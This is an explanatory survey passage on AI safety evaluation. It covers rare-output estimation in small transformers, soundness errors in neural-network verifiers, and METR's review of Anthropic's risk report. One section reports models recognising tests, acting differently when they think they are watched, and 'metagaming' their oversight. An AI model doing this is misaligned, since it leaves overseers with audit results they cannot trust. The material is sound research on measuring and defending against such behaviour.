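Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a small transformer would choose a given target token next when its input was random text. They could find the right answers to this simpler problem by brute force. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always choose the token with the highest logit. The random texts were of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order.

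The target tokens were chosen to have probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. Plain sampling would usually miss the target token in that many runs. The true probabilities were estimated from about 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of text. Even these estimates are rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times.

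Two of the methods use importance sampling. One calculates which tokens tend to raise the target's logit and samples them more often, choosing the token at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole texts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both methods give an estimate of zero if they find no text that triggers the target.

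The other two look at the network's internal numbers, or activations, and need no such text. The simpler one records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit and fits a bell curve to the gap. The more elaborate one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the 512 numbers from which the last layer computes the logits:

1. Run the model on n random texts and record the 512 numbers each time.
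2. Split each record into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, including those from different texts. This gives n² artificial records.
4. Count the share of artificial records for which the target token would win.

With 65,536 runs, QLD has about 4.3 billion combinations to count. Suppose the target wins only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large in one run out of 10,000. If they are independent, both are large once in 100 million runs, so the sample will almost certainly not contain such a run. But it will contain about six or seven large values of each part, and combining them gives roughly the right answer.

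The calculation fails if the parts are not independent. For example, if the remainder is large in a tenth of the runs where the first part is large, the true rate is one in 100,000, a thousand times the estimate. QLD chooses parts that are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still both be extreme in the same run.

Wu and Hilton found that all these approaches beat plain sampling and that importance sampling was generally the most accurate. However, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that the true probabilities are unknown in real use. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment and added their own method, GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting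 to the activations.

| Method | What it samples | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Texts | Often returns zero for the rarest tokens |
| QLD | Recombined activations | Too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
| GA-AMLS | Activations from a fitted distribution | Less bias, but errors vary more from token to token |

The best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. Wu and Hilton's measure, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q, penalises an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by 1.4. QLD does better than GA-AMLS on this measure because it tends to overestimate. When both kinds of error matter about equally, GA-AMLS is better for the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods are similar for the two-layer model. A safety check would normally penalise low estimates more.

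GA-AMLS can also produce estimates that are far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu attribute these underestimates to the fitted distribution, which doesn't match the true activations at the extremes. Because the method changes activations directly, the values it reaches may not correspond to any text. A positive estimate therefore doesn't come with a counterexample, as it would with multilevel splitting on inputs.

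These experiments are still much simpler than the checks a developer needs. They concern one token after a random text, in models with at most four layers, while a harmful reply can run to hundreds of tokens and take countless forms. Parulekar and Liu describe other 2026 work that extends rare-event sampling to whole replies, but it requires generating many replies. Another group's method calculates the distribution of activations without sampling and can outperform sampling, but so far only for simpler networks with random weights.

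### When a model recognises the test

Every estimate so far depends on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so the test can give the wrong rate however many samples it uses. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.19%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is 0.96%, about five times the measured rate. A test could also overestimate the rate, if a model acts more recklessly when it concludes that nothing is at stake.

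Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. They gave transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its work would be overseen.

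| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay of real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column measures whether the model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about being tested during the task. Obvious signs, such as exam-style wording, were often enough for the model to recognize a test. Replay removes most of these signs because the conversations are real up to the last reply. In the alignment tests, monitors also judged more often that recognizing the test had affected the model's decisions.

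Written reasoning may not reveal everything, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence links the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

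These figures don't show whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The same post by cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either. Without an estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for this effect. Researchers could estimate it directly by running matched scenarios with and without the signs of a test and comparing the rates of misbehaviour. The comparison would be imperfect if the model recognised some of the disguised tests.

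### METR's review of Anthropic's methods

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The argument covers what the models can do unnoticed, monitoring and other safeguards, and alignment tests, which the report uses to argue that severe hidden problems are unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

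METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

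A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would often miss a high risk. Suppose an assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should lower that only to about 16% after a "low" result. An argument from limited capabilities does not depend on such tests of the models' intentions, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

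Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR made clarifications and small wording changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) raised a related concern in its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, warning that test recognition might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment.

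On 15 October, five days before METR published the later review, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic will not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The October reviewers had started under the older terms and did not have this access.

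## Errors in the verifier and in the deployed arithmetic

A proof about a small network avoids the uncertainties of testing, but it has to be produced by a program, the verifier. Even if the verifier's method is sound, its "safe" verdict can be false for three reasons. The verifier may have a bug that makes it apply the method incorrectly. Its rounding may move a bound to the wrong side of the limit. Or the verdict may be true of the mathematical network but not of the program that runs in the car or aircraft, because that program also rounds its numbers.

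A false "violated" verdict comes to light as soon as someone runs the network on the supposed counterexample. A false "safe" verdict looks just like a true one. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou returned "safe" for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. (ACT's perfect score in 2026 was on the same benchmark.)

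### Planted counterexamples

One way to catch such errors is to give verifiers false properties whose counterexamples are known but very hard to find. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks for this purpose. (The lead author is Xingjian Zhou, not the Duo Zhou of BICCOS.) Their procedure was:

1. Draw random inputs with random labels, and put a box-shaped region around each. In half of the regions, pick a point close to a corner as the planted counterexample.
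2. Train the network to give the wrong label at that point, but only by a small margin. A larger margin made the point easier to find.
3. At the same time, attack every region with PGD and train the network to give the right label at the points the attack finds. The training reuses the points from the last 300 rounds, because correcting the newest ones alone tended to undo earlier corrections.
4. Attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks. Discard every planted counterexample whose region yields to an attack.

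The benchmark has 26 networks of nine designs, with 10 to 75 inputs each. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. These lie in tiny pockets. In one network with 25 inputs and a region of radius 0.5, the nearest correctly labelled point was on average 0.00026 away from a counterexample. A box of that radius fills about one part in 10⁸² of the region, although a pocket may extend further in some directions.

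Zhou and colleagues then gave four verifiers 100 seconds for each property. Every "safe" verdict on the 206 properties was false.

| Tool | False "safe" verdicts | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting neurons, 7 when splitting inputs | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting neurons, 4 when splitting inputs | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh neurons, two vision transformers |
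| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute their bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer replaces small squares of an image with their averages. The library assumed that each square starts where the previous one ends, and gave wrong bounds without any warning when the squares were spaced differently. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

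Because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library, they would have confirmed each other's false verdicts. Agreement from a second tool is much better evidence if that tool uses different code. A bug can also go unnoticed when a tool gives correct answers. For example, neither tool returned a false "safe" on another average pooling network with ten planted counterexamples.

PyRAT gave no wrong verdicts on the 186 false properties it could process, but it returned neither "safe" nor "violated" for any of them, so the absence of errors is weak evidence that it is reliable. Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou supports the vision transformers on which the older Marabou failed most often.

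### Errors in the competitions

The annual competition has also included SoundnessBench. In 2025 all its properties were false, so a "safe" verdict probably meant a bug, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Tools found valid counterexamples to 45 of the 60 properties in the 2026 version, five tools all returned "safe" for another 14, and one property remains unresolved.

Ladner and colleagues count each tool's errors across the whole 2026 main track. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, ACT 10, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. PyRAT, Vibecheck, NNV, Bright and n2v had none. The counts include both false "safe" verdicts and "violated" verdicts that lacked a valid counterexample, and the second kind is much less dangerous. Agate, a newcomer, had the most errors, 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that processes its counterexamples.

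The results limit what some of the other errors could have been. On the ACAS Xu networks, ACT made three errors but received credit for 46 of the 47 false properties, so at least two of its errors were "violated" verdicts on properties that other tools proved true. α,β-CROWN's single error was on the open SoundnessBench property. It was presumably an invalid counterexample, since no tool had a valid one and a "safe" verdict would therefore have counted as correct. NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench are more worrying because they all concern properties that other tools showed to be false, so NeuralSAT either declared them safe or supplied invalid counterexamples.

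Vibecheck's clean record means only that no valid counterexample contradicted any of its 1,947 "safe" verdicts.

A tool can also prove the wrong property. The competition's original format for properties, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own code to read it, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it in several programming languages. Every benchmark in the main track now has a version in the new format, and the organisers want to drop the old format in 2027.

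Developers can look for bugs without waiting for a competition. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value falls within its computed bounds. In the two-input example from earlier sections, the input (1, 1) gives the first neuron a weighted sum of 2, so a tool that reports an upper limit of 1.5 for that neuron must contain an error. This check takes little computing time, but it misses errors that affect only inputs outside the sample. Developers can also test a verifier on the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, because their correct verdicts are known in advance. The competition organisers are considering using those verdicts for scoring.

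### Rounding inside the tool

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits: about seven decimal digits in single precision and sixteen in double precision. Suppose an output must be at most 2.6, and its exact upper bound is 2.60000001, slightly above the limit. Single precision has no number between about 2.5999999 and 2.6000001, so a verifier using it rounds the bound to the nearer value, 2.5999999, and returns "safe" without having proved it.

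Some tools prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, the bound becomes 2.6000001 and the verdict is correctly "unknown". PyRAT's developers said in 2025 that it was sound under floating-point arithmetic. Their 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs, and PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year.

Tools that hand part of the work to an optimisation solver also depend on the solver's rounding. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifier set-ups on a network that Zombori and colleagues designed in 2021 to provoke numerical errors in solvers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly failed, while the other five, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, passed.

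### When the deployed program gives a different answer

Even a tool that rounds perfectly can return a verdict that is wrong for the deployed network. In exact arithmetic, the order of additions makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic it does. Double precision can store 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but not 2⁵³ + 1, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again. The two orders therefore have different results:

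- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

A verifier that adds in the second order makes no rounding errors, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1, the correct mathematical sum. But if the deployed program adds in the first order, it outputs 0, which is outside those bounds. A verifier that used the first order would round 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ for the lower bound and up to 2⁵³ + 2 for the upper bound. Its final bounds would be 0 and 2, which contain both answers.

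Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the deployed program may add in any order, for every standard rounding rule there are numbers and an order for which interval bounds miss a possible output. The bounds from CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes are no safer, because when the inputs are fixed numbers, as here, CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic and the zonotope tools give only slightly wider intervals. Neural networks have the same problem because every neuron computes a sum. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it would still analyze the mathematical network rather than the deployed one.

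The bounds do hold if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest output to get a lower bound, and the order that gives the highest output to get an upper bound. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find the lowest output, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

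In practice, the order of operations often varies with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers that work normally under some kinds of arithmetic and give wrong labels under others. On the same GPU with the same library, one classifier labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

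They tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 images. A set-up failed if it called any image safe.

| What changes in the deployed program | Set-ups that failed |
|---|---|
| Precision (single or double) | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 6 of 10: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three set-ups of β-CROWN |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

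Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder version to luck, since nothing in those tools guarantees the right result. The failures on the hardest version are less alarming, because none of the eight combinations of hardware, library and batch size they tested produced the wrong labels. They argue that a verifier should still cover such orders of operations, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use.

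### Networks that nobody has tampered with

These tests show that the deployed network can differ from the verified one by any amount if someone has designed it to. The result matters most to a developer who takes a network from an untrusted source. In a network from ordinary training, the differences are normally small. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a neuron's weighted sum, in any order, to about

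n × u × S

where n is the number of terms, S is the sum of their absolute values, and u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double. With 1,000 terms and S = 100, the error is at most about 0.006 in single precision, and usually much smaller because individual errors partly cancel.

Such an error can change a verdict only if an output is very close to the limit. Outputs do come this close in ordinary networks, as the near-miss counterexamples for the sentence classifiers showed in 2025. Szász and colleagues also cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced adversarial inputs in 2025 just by changing the order of operations.

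Branch and bound makes narrow margins more likely because it stops splitting a part of the problem as soon as the bound clears the limit. The finished proof may therefore clear the limit by less than the rounding error. The network's real outputs may stay much further from the limit, but the proof doesn't establish that.

### Remedies

No single remedy deals with all three causes.

| Remedy | Bug in the tool | Rounding in the tool | Different deployed arithmetic |
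|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying counterexamples | "Violated" verdicts only | "Violated" verdicts only | "Violated" verdicts only |
| Safety margin | No | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough |
| Fixed-point arithmetic | No | Yes, if the tool uses it too | Yes |
| Proof with a separate checker | Yes | Yes, if the checker is exact | No |
| Verified verifier | Yes | If the proof covers rounding | If the proof covers the deployed program |

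Running the deployed program on a counterexample takes almost no time and shows whether that program really violates the property. If the program's results vary between runs, the developer has to repeat the run. For the 2026 competition, the organisers fixed the software versions and used a CPU for every replay. Ladner and colleagues point out that this makes the outcome reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases, because the reference program rounds as well.

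Replay can't confirm a "safe" verdict. But searches and random tests can run the deployed program from the start, and their results then apply to it directly. The method that Bak and Tran used for ACAS Xu can also run the deployed program, because it runs the network once for each grid cell. Its results then apply to that program if the developer keeps the rounding of inputs and the program always gives the same output for the same input.

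A developer can leave a safety margin by proving that an output stays below 2.59 when the requirement is 2.6. The proof then covers the deployed program if its output never differs from the exact one by more than 0.01. As with a surrogate, the developer has to prove this limit rather than estimate it from sample inputs, for example by applying the formula above to each neuron and tracking the errors through the later layers. The formula can also reveal suspicious weights. For the sum with 2⁵³, it gives an error bound of about 6, far more than any sensible margin.

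Requiring a margin for rounding error makes some true properties impossible to prove, and worst-case errors can grow quickly in deep networks. The competition does not require such a margin. Research on certificates that account for rounding continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

A fixed-point program stores each number as a whole-number multiple of a small step, such as 1/128. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order unless the total becomes too large to store. Only other operations, such as multiplication, round their results, and the rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising way to get verdicts that hold for the deployed network. However, the developer has to convert the network, which can reduce its accuracy, and prove that no sum overflows. The competition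 still checks counterexamples in floating-point arithmetic.

A verifier can output a proof of a "safe" verdict for a much simpler program to check. For branch and bound, the proof lists all the cases and shows why each contains no violation. In the two-input example, one case has both neurons on, so y = 2x₁. A violation would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.6, but the input region requires x₁ ≤ 1. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 2.6 ≤ 2, which is impossible. For this case, the proof only has to record the multipliers 1 and 2. The checker repeats the sum in exact fractions and confirms that the cases cover the whole region.

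If the verifier must output a proof with each verdict, a checker can reject invalid proofs, so a bug in the verifier cannot get a false verdict accepted. These proofs can be very large. *Reluplex* needed an average of about 37,000 splits for one ACAS Xu property, and a proof would have to include a similar number of cases. The proof also covers only the mathematical network, not the arithmetic used in deployment.

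Zhou and colleagues note that proof production has been tied to a specific verifier, so it can't test most other tools. Research on proof production has grown since then, including work on compressed networks in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. The competition did not require proofs in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

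Developers can instead prove the verifier's code correct once, which covers all its later verdicts. This takes specialist work, and a change to the code may require a new proof. That is a serious drawback for tools like α,β-CROWN, whose developers keep adding new techniques. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) aims to automate part of this work, and researchers have also built a formally verified robustness certifier. None of the developers who entered the 2026 competition described their tool as formally verified. A proof checker is easier to verify because it is much smaller and doesn't have to change whenever the verifier gets a new search method.
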